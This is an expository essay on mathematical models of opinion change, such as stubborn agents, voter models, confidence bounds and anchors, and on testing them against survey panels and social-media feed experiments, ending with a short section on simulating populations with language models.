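With one stubborn agent, everyone comes to agree. Several stubborn agents with different opinions prevent agreement, and the outcome then depends on how people meet. If everyone averages the opinions of all their contacts in every round, each person's opinion settles at a fixed point between those of the stubborn agents. A person's anchor is in effect a stubborn agent that only they can hear, so the same calculation applies.

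In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) model people who meet in random pairs, which is closer to daily life. When two people meet, one moves part of the way towards the other's opinion. They proved that if stubborn agents with different views can influence a person, directly or through others, that person never settles on an opinion and never reaches lasting agreement with anyone else.

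In the simplest case, A always says $0, C always says $100, and B is equally likely to meet either and moves halfway towards their opinion each time. B will sometimes meet A ten times in a row and end up close to $0, and later do the same with C and end up close to $100. In the long run, B's opinion is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. B's average over time is $50 no matter how far B moves at each meeting, but larger moves produce larger swings. B is typically about $11 from the average when moving a tenth of the way, $29 when moving halfway, and $50 when simply adopting the latest opinion.

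With two people in a line between the stubborn agents A and C, each person's long-run average equals the average of their neighbours' long-run averages. This gives 33 for the person next to A and 67 for the person next to C. A random walk gives the same answer. It starts at a person and keeps stepping to a random contact until it reaches a stubborn agent. The chance of reaching each agent first is that agent's weight in the person's average. From the person next to A, the walk ends at A two times in three. The initial opinions of the people in between don't affect the long-run averages.

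Acemoglu and colleagues showed that in a large network where a random walk wanders nearly everywhere before it meets a stubborn agent, most people's opinions have almost the same long-run average and variability. People may still disagree at any given moment, because their opinions may fluctuate almost independently.

### Constant random noise

Suppose A, B and C each get a small random nudge after every round, typically of 1 dollar, instead of hearing a stubborn source. Under plain averaging they stay close together, but the group drifts because every nudge permanently shifts its opinion. After 100 rounds the group is typically about 6 dollars from where it started, and after 10,000 rounds about 61. With anchors and a susceptibility of 0.5, each person stays about 1.1 dollars from their resting place, however long the nudges continue.

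The main prediction of confidence-bound models, that groups beyond each other's reach stay apart forever, no longer holds when opinions also change at random. If the five people at 0.13 and 0.80 are nudged by typically 0.01 a round, the two groups drift, and after several thousand rounds they will probably have come within 0.25 of each other and merged. The merged group is then very unlikely to split, because that would take a jump of 0.25.

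The result depends on the form of the noise. Starnini and colleagues mention versions in which people occasionally adopt a random opinion, return to one they held earlier, or have a bound that varies. Someone who jumps to a random opinion may create agreement by landing between two camps and bringing them together, or may break it up by landing far from both and starting a new one.

### When people copy instead of averaging

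Many decisions, such as a vote in a referendum, allow no middle position. The *voter model* can represent such decisions. Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury introduced it in 1973 to describe animals fighting over territory. Everyone holds one of two opinions, and in each round a person adopts the current opinion of someone they listen to, chosen at random. Here we assume that A, B and C choose each person, including themselves, with a probability equal to the weight they give that person in the influence matrix.

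In any finite connected group, random copying eventually produces unanimity, and opinions then stop changing because there is nobody different to copy. Mossel and Tamuz prove that the probability of "yes" winning is the total long-run influence of the people who start with "yes". B has half the influence, so if only B starts with "yes", "yes" wins half the time, even though the other two people start with "no". The proof uses the averaging model to calculate probabilities in the copying model. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, the probability that A says "yes" after ten rounds equals the number A would hold after ten rounds of averaging with the same weights.

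Averaging opinions can find the truth more reliably than copying them. Suppose each person in a large crowd, where everyone has equal influence, starts with the right answer with probability 0.6. If the right answer is coded as 1 and the wrong one as 0, averaging gives a number close to 0.6, which rounds to the right answer. Copying leads to a unanimous crowd that is right only 60% of the time, however large it is.

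A variant fixes this by letting people hold opinions strongly or weakly. When two strong opponents meet, both keep their opinions but hold them weakly. Someone with a strong opinion converts a weak opponent, and two weak opponents adopt the same opinion, chosen at random. If people also keep swapping places in the network, the initial majority opinion always wins.

Unanimity can take a very long time to reach. When anyone can meet anyone, the time grows in proportion to the population, so if each person copies somebody once a day, a city of a million would need on the order of a million days. Starnini and colleagues give longer times for sparser networks. With N people in a line, each hearing only their neighbours, the time grows as N². A forecast of eventual consensus from this model is therefore no use for predicting the next election.

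A few committed people on each side are enough to prevent consensus. In 2007 the physicist Mauro Mobilia and co-authors studied equal numbers of these *zealots* for two opinions and found that how widely opinion swings depends on the number of zealots, not the number of ordinary voters. In a large, freely mixing population with one zealot on each side, every split of the vote is equally likely. With ten on each side, the split is typically 11 points from half and half, and with a hundred, about 3.5 points. Collective opinion is therefore steadier when both sides have more zealots.

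Random changes of mind have a similar effect, but whether they steady a group depends on its size. In a simulation of 500 people that Starnini and colleagues present, when spontaneous changes are very rare, the group is near unanimity most of the time and occasionally flips to near unanimity on the other side. When they are forty times as frequent, the group stays near an even split. The rate of change that separates these two patterns falls as the population grows, so at any fixed rate, a large enough population stays mixed.

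In a small board or a clique of traders, 95% support is weak evidence that the view is settled. The group's opinion can flip again without an outside cause, and an observer who looks for a triggering event may invent one.

### A change in who listens to whom

If B and C fall out and each shifts the weight they gave the other onto their own opinion, the effect depends on whether they already agreed. Under plain averaging, if all three had reached a consensus of 35, their opinions stay the same at first. But if something then raises B's opinion by 30, A and B settle at 55 while C stays at 35, whereas before the falling-out all three would have settled at 50. A poll taken before that change would not have shown that the group had lost its ability to return to consensus.

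When people have anchors, the change appears immediately. The three opinions move from 9.2, 27.5 and 75.8 dollars to 5.7, 17.1 and 100, and the gap between A and C widens from 67 to 94 dollars, although nobody's anchor has changed. In a signed network, changing one tie can matter even more. For example, a new friendship between camps can turn lasting division into general indifference.

In a confidence-bound model, people change whom they listen to by becoming more or less tolerant, and mending a split may take far more tolerance than preventing one. The five people in the example would have agreed if their bound had been 0.40 from the start. Once they have separated into camps at 0.13 and 0.80, a bound of 0.40 has no effect, and only one above 0.67 would reunite them.

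| Disturbance | Plain averaging | Anchors | Confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off shift | Everyone moves for good, in proportion to the person's influence | Fades completely | A small one moves the group, a large one cuts the person off |
| Source that never yields | Everyone ends at its position | Limited shift that ends when the source stops | Draws in people within reach, no direct effect on others |
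| Constant small nudges | The group stays together and drifts without limit | Opinions vary around fixed points | Groups drift and eventually merge |
| Change in who listens to whom | No effect at consensus, but the next shock may divide the group | Resting places move at once | Greater tolerance may come too late |

A past disturbance, such as a scandal, can help test whether people have anchors. A drift back afterwards points to anchors, as it does after a discussion. If the opinion stayed where the scandal left it, people may have been averaging or may have changed their anchors. People who heard about the scandal only through others should eventually have moved as far as those it affected directly if everyone was averaging, but less far if people had anchors.

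### People who post and people who only read

On social media, who hears whom changes from hour to hour. *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media* (Theologis, Gionis and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the anchor model. In each round, every user reads their feed with one probability and posts with another. When a friend doesn't post or the user doesn't read, the weight the friend's opinion would have had goes to the user's own previous opinion.

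They proved that opinions in a connected network never settle if anchors differ, everyone has some attachment to their own anchor, and each person's chances of posting and of reading are above zero and below one. The probability of finding each user at each opinion does settle. The average opinions follow the ordinary anchor model, with each weight multiplied by the chance that one person reads and the other posts.

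For example, let A, B and C each read half the time and post half the time, with a susceptibility of 0.5. The weight each person puts on anyone else's opinion falls to a quarter of its former value, and the long-run averages of their opinions are 2.6, 23.0 and 91.4 instead of 9.2, 27.5 and 75.8. Three people who read and post constantly and have a susceptibility of 0.2 would reach exactly the same values. We therefore can't tell from average opinions whether people are stubborn or just seldom online, but we can tell from how much their opinions vary over time, because the opinions of constant readers and posters would stay at those values.

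How often people read and post also affects the usual measures of division. Theologis and colleagues simulated two communities of 50 people with opposite anchors. When one community neither read nor posted, polarization (the variance of everyone's opinions) peaked at about 0.25, but disagreement, which counts only differences between people in contact, was close to zero. When that community read and posted all the time, polarization fell to about 0.2 and disagreement reached its maximum. A platform that measured only disagreement would therefore have judged the first case a success, even though polarization was highest there.

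They also computed how a platform could reduce the sum of the two measures by changing how often users post and read. Changing posting rates helped much more than changing reading rates, and the best solutions amplified moderates. The networks in these tests came from real websites, but the opinions, anchors and users' habits were invented, so the results show how the model works and are not evidence that such a policy would work on a real platform.

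### Camps that swap sides

In the models with random meetings, opinions fluctuate because of chance or competing sources. Kumar and Yao (2026), in *Analysis and Consensus Control of Emergent Dynamic Polarization in Minimally-Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics*, found lasting oscillation without either. If d is the difference between a person's opinion and the average of the opinions they hear, then

new opinion = own opinion − γd + γad³.

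The number γ measures how strongly people react to a difference, and the term with a weakens the reaction when the difference is large. At γ = 1 and a = 0, people move to the average of the others. At γ = 2, they overshoot the average and end up equally far from it on the other side.

Consensus stops being stable when γ passes a threshold. In a group of N people who hear all the others equally, the threshold is 2(N − 1)/N, which is close to 2 for a large group. Just above it, people split into two equal camps that swap positions every round. With γ = 2.2 and a = 1, the two camps in a large group end up alternating between 0.30 and −0.30. Kumar and Yao also proved that slightly uneven networks can produce camps of unequal size that swap positions in the same way.

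The mathematics is sound, but the behaviour is hard to recognise in real people. They would all have to respond to disagreement by moving past the other side's position at the same moment. If they moved at different times, they would still overshoot, but the camps would no longer trade places in step. Kumar and Yao mention other models in which opinions fluctuate because information arrives late, or in which outside influences, such as shifts in the public mood about policy, change polarization. For a forecaster, late information or a shift in public mood may be a more likely cause of swings than everyone overshooting at once.

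In this model, fixing one agent's opinion is enough to restore consensus on that opinion, as long as the others start close enough to it. A single manipulator can likewise bring a group of agents who average opinions to agree with it.

### Steady averages and restless people

Suppose a thousand people are in B's position, and each repeatedly meets A's side or C's side at random and moves halfway towards it. After a while, a poll of them will give an average within about 2 dollars of 50 nearly every time, and the spread will stay steady, with about a hundred people in every ten-dollar band. But someone interviewed today and again much later will have moved by 33 dollars on average. Everyone's opinion keeps changing, even though nearly every summary of the population is constant.

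If the same people adopt the latest opinion outright, half are at 0 and half at 100 at any time. The spread measure is then at its maximum, as it would be in a country split between two immovable camps, but about half of these people will have changed sides between two distant interviews. Theologis and colleagues make this distinction exact for their model by writing polarization as the differences between people's average opinions plus the fluctuation of individuals around those averages, minus any movement that everyone shares. In the example, everyone has the same average opinion, so all of the polarization comes from fluctuation.

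Only repeated interviews with the same people can distinguish a public whose members hold steady but different opinions from one whose members keep changing their minds, and even then some apparent changes will be careless answers. If individuals keep changing their minds, a campaign achieves little by converting one of them, because the next few conversations will undo it. The collective opinion then depends on the stubborn sources and on how often people meet them, so the campaign has to add a source, remove one or change who hears it. If people's opinions stay near their own anchors, more broadcasting moves them only a little, and the campaign has to change what people want.

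## Fitting a model to data and testing its forecasts

The weights, anchors and bounds of A, B and C were given. For a real public, a forecaster has to estimate them from past opinions and then test whether the model predicts later ones. Testing is hard because public opinion usually moves slowly, so assuming that the next survey will look like the last one is often a good forecast.

### The procedure in order

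1. *Choose the data.* The series should put the same question to comparable samples several times, and opinion should have moved by more than chance differences between samples would produce.
2. *Set the scale.* Most models need numbers between 0 and 1, so an answer of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 becomes 0.7.
3. *Estimate the parameters on the early years.* Start the model from the real answers in the first survey, run it, and measure how far its output lies from the second survey. Start again from the real second survey to predict the third, and so on. Then search for the parameter values that give the smallest total error. If the model involves chance, run it many times with each set of values and average the errors.
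4. *Forecast the later years* with those values, without adjusting them.
5. *Compare* the errors with those of a forecast that nothing will change from one survey to the next.

The third step also requires deciding how many of the model's rounds of conversation correspond to the time between surveys, which may be two years. Nobody knows this number. A modeller can estimate it as one more parameter, which gives the model more freedom to fit the early years.

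Forecasters often leave out the fifth step, which is to compare the model's error with that of random guessing. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) show why it matters in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*. If one model has an error of 5.0 and another an error of 4.8, the second is better, but neither is useful if random guessing has an error of 2.3.

### Scoring a forecast against no change

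Moor-Smith and Carpentras use this score:

explained variance = 1 − (total error of the model) / (total error of the no-change forecast).

A model scores 1 if its forecasts are perfect, 0 if they are only as accurate as assuming no change, and below 0 if they are worse. The error for each survey is the *Wasserstein distance* between the forecast and the real distribution of answers, which is the smallest average distance that people would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

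Suppose a question has three possible answers, at 0, 0.5 and 1. The table gives the percentage of people choosing each.

| Survey | Real answers | No-change forecast | Its error | Model's forecast | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 40, 30 | | | | |
| 2 | 20, 40, 40 | 30, 40, 30 | 0.10 | 25, 40, 35 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 20, 50, 30 | 20, 40, 40 | 0.05 | 15, 40, 45 | 0.10 |

Between the first two surveys, a tenth of the people moved the whole length of the scale, so the no-change forecast has an error of 0.10. The model predicted half of that movement, so its error is 0.05 and its score for the second survey is 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. The model then predicted that the trend would continue, but opinion reversed. Its error for the third survey is 0.10, against 0.05 for the no-change forecast, so it scores −1. Over both surveys, each forecast has a total error of 0.15, so the model scores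 0.

### Four models and six surveys

Moor-Smith and Carpentras tested four models with this procedure. Two are the confidence-bound rules, in which people either meet in pairs or average the opinions of everyone within the bound. The third comes from experiments on how individuals change their opinions. The fourth, by Peter Duggins, places people on a map and gives each person levels of intolerance, susceptibility and conformity.

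They first checked that the procedure could work. For each model they created 100 artificial histories, each with 1,000 simulated people and ten surveys, and tested whether fitting the same model to the first five surveys would recover its behaviour. When opinions in a history had moved a lot, it did, and the fitted models scored about as well as a rerun with the true parameters. Small amounts of random noise in the histories did little harm, except with the Duggins model, which did badly even without noise. As the noise grew, the scores fell towards zero.

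When opinions had moved little, even the true model could do worse than the no-change forecast. If one pair of people meets between two surveys, the no-change forecast is wrong only about that pair. A rerun of the true model will probably pick a different pair and so be wrong about both pairs. The Duggins model draws new traits for everyone in each run, and 72% of its reruns did worse than the no-change forecast.

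The real data came from the European Social Survey, which has interviewed people in over 30 countries every two years since 2002. Moor-Smith and Carpentras kept the eleven countries that had followed the standard method in all eleven rounds. They then looked for questions on which the distances between successive surveys added up to at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the questions that passed were political. They chose six series:

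- trust in other people in Hungary
- happiness in Portugal
- religious belief in Portugal
- attitudes to immigration in the United Kingdom
- trust in the United Nations in Slovenia
- satisfaction with democracy in Finland

On all six, the scores of all four models lay around zero, and no model consistently beat the assumption of no change.

This happened because the parameter search had found values that switched the models off. In the pair rule, this means almost no meetings, or a confidence bound so narrow that nobody listens to anyone. In the Duggins model, it means a social reach of zero. Moor-Smith and Carpentras call this "freezing". Fitted parameters therefore may not describe real people. A fitted bound near zero looks like evidence of closed minds, but it may only mean that the model added nothing useful.

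### Why the scores were so low

Moor-Smith and Carpentras conclude that real opinion doesn't seem to follow any of the four models. They argue that the six series moved enough for the procedure to have recovered the right model if it had been one of the four. This is the most direct test of the models' forecasts described here, and its result is discouraging. But a low score can have several causes, some of which have little to do with how people influence one another.

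One cause is that the pair rule keeps the average opinion fixed when everyone has the same bound. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never smaller than the gap between their averages. So if trust in the United Nations falls by 0.05 across the whole population, the no-change forecast misses by 0.05, and the pair rule can at best match it by also predicting no change. If a public reacts to wars, recessions and scandals, the fitted pair rule will therefore predict no change, even if people influence each other exactly as the rule describes. A fairer test would add a term to the model for news that reaches everyone.

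Chance differences between samples can also look like changes in opinion. Suppose 1,500 people answer in each round and spread their answers evenly over an eleven-point scale. Even if public opinion hasn't changed, two samples will typically lie about 0.012 apart. Over the ten steps between eleven rounds, that adds up to about 0.12. The threshold for the whole series is 0.3, so part of the movement in a series near the threshold could be noise, which no model can forecast.

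The survey also interviews different people each time. A modeller has to assume that the samples represent the same population, and can test only whether the overall distribution moves as predicted, not whether individuals do. The population itself changes as older people die and younger ones turn eighteen, which none of the calculations above allows for.

Moor-Smith and Carpentras point out that their score favours predictable models. They compare opinion to a fair die, for which the right forecast gives each face an equal chance. Someone who forecasts a single roll from one simulated roll will usually be wrong, even with a perfect model of the die. A better score would reward a model for giving high probability to what happened. The test also used a small sample of six series and four models, and it left out plain averaging and the Friedkin and Johnsen rule.

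### Unequal steps on a survey scale

Before fitting a model, a modeller has to turn answers into numbers, and the usual coding assumes that the steps on a scale are equal. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) note in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* that this treats a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equal to a move from "disagree" to "agree", which may not be reasonable.

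Suppose people's actual support for a tax ranges from 0 to 100. Those below 10 say "strongly disagree", those from 10 to 50 "disagree", those from 50 to 90 "agree" and the rest "strongly agree". The modeller codes the four answers as 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. People at 48 and 52 nearly agree but are coded a third of the scale apart, while people at 52 and 88 get the same code.

This affects confidence-bound models most. On a four-point scale coded this way, any bound below 0.33 stops people with different answers from influencing each other, so a bound of 0.3 has the same effect at the start as a bound of 0. On an eleven-point scale, the same happens below 0.1. A coarse answer scale can therefore keep opinions in the model from changing, regardless of how real people behave.

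Midpoints cause a similar problem. Starnini and colleagues observe that a scale from 1 to 10 has no middle option, but that many respondents probably treat 5 as the middle. When the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, a 5 becomes 0.44, so a model would start with many neutral people recorded as leaning slightly to one side. A modeller can check how much such choices matter by repeating the analysis with different spacings between the answers. If the forecast changes direction, it depends on how the answers were coded.

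### Different rules, same distribution

The other trap is that very different processes can produce the same change in the totals. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, split the average change in a population into three parts:

average change = rate × strength × direction.

The rate is the share of people who changed, the strength is how far they moved on average, and the direction is the share of changers who moved up minus the share who moved down. Suppose average support for a tax rises by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone may have moved up by 10 (rate 1 × strength 10 × direction 1), a tenth of the people may have gone from total opposition to total support (0.1 × 100 × 1), or half may have moved by 40, three quarters of them up and one quarter down (0.5 × 40 × 0.5). The first case looks like a broadcaster slowly influencing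 everyone, the second looks like a few sudden conversions, and in the third the population is also splitting.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly, in a *panel* survey, would show how their opinions changed if their answers were exact. But people misread questions or answer carelessly, and yes-or-no questions hide small shifts. Keskintürk and colleagues therefore simulate many possible histories, with different rates, strengths and directions of opinion change and different amounts of error in the answers, and keep those that reproduce the pattern of changes in the real panel. They applied this method to American support for legalising marijuana, which rose from about 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later. A small shift among many people and a complete switch by a few could both account for the data. The method can narrow down how many people changed and by how much, but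 it can't identify which people changed except under very narrow conditions.

The same ambiguity affects opinion models. If two rules fit past totals equally well but predict different effects of a campaign, those totals can't show which rule is right. The forecaster should simulate the campaign with both and report the range of results.

### Testing anchors with yes-or-no answers

Anchor models are harder to test because, whatever the final opinions, some set of anchors fits them. The problem gets worse when people reveal only a yes or a no. In *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) study whether any version of the anchor model could have produced a given record of such answers. They assume each person has a hidden opinion between 0 and 1 and says yes if it is above a threshold.

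It can be hard to infer susceptibility from yes-or-no answers. A, B and C want taxes of 0, 20 and 100 dollars, and each says yes if they currently want at least 50. With a susceptibility of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, A and B say no and C says yes in every round. A researcher who saw only these answers could not tell people who ignore each other from people who give four fifths of their weight to others. The researcher could rule out a susceptibility of 0.95, because C would then switch to no in the third round.

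Xing and colleagues make this kind of elimination systematic. They can't check every possible starting opinion and level of stubbornness, so they use a computer program to search a coarse grid of values for a match with the data. They prove that if nothing on the grid matches, even with some allowance for error, no model with values near those grid points matches either. If something does match, the anchor model is only a possible explanation. In one test with ten people and nine rounds after the first, the program could return several sets of parameters that gave the same answers.

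The method needs a good estimate of who listens to whom, and assumes that few people are close to the threshold. It has been tested only on artificial data. The most useful lesson is that outside information helps more than extra computing. In a test with 200 simulated people, telling the program who never changed their minds, and what opinions they started with, made the search faster in most cases.

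### Do people change for good?

Panels can test the more basic question of whether adults' opinions change lastingly at all. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two simple accounts. In the *active updating* account, a person's answer is their last answer plus the effect of whatever has happened since, so each change carries forward. In the *settled dispositions* account, a person has a fixed baseline, and each answer is that baseline plus a temporary disturbance.

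Three interviews are enough to tell them apart. Suppose someone rates a policy 2 and then 6. If people update, the best forecast of the third answer is 6. If they have a fixed baseline, both answers are equally good evidence of it, and the best forecast is 4. Kiley and Vaisey fit

third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer.

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The number φ is 0.5 if people return to a baseline and rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common.

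Kiley and Vaisey applied this model to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. For 75 questions they found no evidence of lasting change, and for most of the others φ was only slightly above 0.5. When asked whether a woman pregnant after rape should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews. If they were all fluctuating around a baseline, about 129 should have kept the new answer at the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people as evidence of lasting change. This count is a little low, because the 129 already includes half of the people who changed for good. Correcting for this gives about 37 people, which is still under 2% of the sample.

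Lasting change was more common in particular places.

- *Young adults.* On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, all sign of updating disappeared after the age of 30.
- *Opinions with outside support.* People who changed party, started going to church or bought a gun tended to stay changed. A party registration or a circle of friends at church holds the change in place.
- *Issues in the news.* All six questions about gay rights showed updating, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions.
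- *Questions whose subject changed.* Confidence in the executive branch had a φ of 0.95 in the panel that spanned a change of president.

Other researchers have disputed how to describe these results more than the results themselves. Vaisey and Kiley used a method that draws on all three answers instead of predicting only the last. Across 536 combinations of question and panel, settled dispositions fitted better in 71%, updating fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used panels that ran for up to 36 years and gave each person their own straight-line trend. With this method, most questions showed some lasting change.

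Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that the two sides agree more than they seem to, because the changes Lersch found averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. They measured lasting change on 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. After setting aside fluctuations and errors, changes within people accounted for a median of 9.4% of the remaining variation, and at most 26% on any question. Differences between people accounted for the rest. On more than 80% of the American questions, lasting change mattered less among college graduates than among others.

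Kiley and Vaisey's φ measures whether individuals change relative to each other, so it misses any shift that moves everybody in the same direction, which the constant α captures instead. They attribute the rise in support for legalising marijuana mainly to younger people replacing older ones. But if about 2% of adults are replaced each year, replacement could add at most 20 points in ten years, even if everyone who died opposed legalisation and every newcomer supported it. Support rose by nearly 25 points in less time, so some people must have changed their minds.

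### What the panels imply for anchors

The anchor model predicts that people drift back to a personal baseline after a one-off shift. Plain averaging in a large group also predicts that someone pushed away from the others will drift back, but to the same opinion as everyone else. People in these panels return to baselines that stay far apart. The anchor model can produce both the return and the lasting differences, but plain averaging can't.

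Panels support attachment to a position more strongly than they support the other half of the Friedkin and Johnsen rule, in which people keep part of what they hear from others. Someone with a susceptibility of 0 who answers carelessly also looks like a person with an anchor, and errors in the answers push φ towards 0.5 however people behave. The laboratory groups whose members moved towards each other within minutes are evidence of influence, but nobody checked two years later whether the change had lasted.

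If a person's answers vary around a fixed baseline, the average of their last two answers predicts the next one with a typical error about 13% smaller than the latest answer alone. Forecasts for individuals should therefore be compared with the average of each person's past answers. A person's anchor should also be estimated from several interviews, because a single interview mixes the anchor with that day's temporary variation.

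Public opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that each year 2% of adults die and are replaced by people turning eighteen, and that 20% of those who die support a policy, compared with 70% of those who turn eighteen. Support then rises by one percentage point a year. Models with a fixed set of people leave this out, and over a decade it may affect opinion more than social influence does.

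### Changing what people see

Panel studies are observational, so they can't show what would happen if people heard different things. Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with researchers at Meta to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 14.7% from the other side. Only about 7% of what users saw was political. The researchers then recruited 23,377 users and, for a randomly chosen group of them, moved content from like-minded sources down the feed for three months. Content from these sources fell to 36.2%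 of what the group saw, compared with 53.7% for the other users. Much of what replaced it came from sources on neither side, and exposure to the other side rose only modestly. The group also saw uncivil language less often.

Participants' attitudes didn't measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues had specified eight measures in advance, including how extreme people's views were, how they felt about the other party and whether they believed false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure.

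Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced social media users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. After three months, their views on issues, feelings about the other side and political knowledge had not changed significantly. In another experiment in the project, covered in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, cutting reshared posts made no difference to attitudes either.

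The Nyhan experiment counts against some models more than others. In a rough version of it, like-minded sources are at 1, opposing ones at −1 and the rest at 0. If the other side's share of the feed rises from 15% to 20%, the average opinion in the feed falls from 0.39 to 0.16. Under plain averaging, users whose opinions matched the old feed at the start, and who give the feed 1% of their weight each day and their current opinion the rest, would move by about a third of a standard deviation in 80 days. The experiment would easily have detected that. With anchors, users who give the feed a weight of 0.1 and put the rest on a fixed position of 1 would move by only about 0.02 standard deviations. The experiment could rule out a shift of 0.12, but the feed would need a weight of about 0.4 to produce one.

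The result is much more consistent with people having anchored opinions than with people absorbing a little of their feed every day, but it can't distinguish a small influence from none.

Critics of the Meta studies have objected mainly to the setting, because most users had spent years with the algorithm before the experiments began. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that the studies could not show whether this earlier exposure had already shaped users' views. It also reports an independent experiment by Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues with 4,965 active X users in the United States in 2023, in which effects of the algorithmic feed persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. If an algorithm changes people's views and the changes persist after it is turned off, experiments that only turn it off will miss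 its effect. Such persistence would also be a problem for models with a fixed anchor, which should pull people back once the influence stops, unless the feed had changed the anchor itself or left users following different accounts.

The experiments also ran at an unusual time, the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when people hear about politics everywhere and many have already made up their minds. Each experiment changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users, while their friends saw the same posts as before. If a platform changed everybody's feed, people would also hear from friends whose opinions had shifted, and in most of the models above such indirect effects add to the direct one. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, reads the findings as showing the limits of changing feed algorithms to reduce polarization, which seems right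 for changes of this size and length.

### Populations simulated with language models

Researchers have begun to simulate populations in which a language model plays each person, reading what the others write and replying in words. Starnini and colleagues include these agents among the field's new directions, partly because the older rules can handle only numbers. If such a population drifts towards agreement, the agents may be influencing each other, or they may be giving answers the model would have produced anyway, since one model often plays everybody. Running the same agents without letting them communicate would distinguish these explanations. The procedure above can test whether the agents can stand in for people, if each agent starts from a real respondent's answers and the forecast is compared with a forecast of no change. The test should use surveys published after the language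 model's training ended, because earlier results may be in its training data. A simulated population that always converges would score below zero on any public whose disagreements last.
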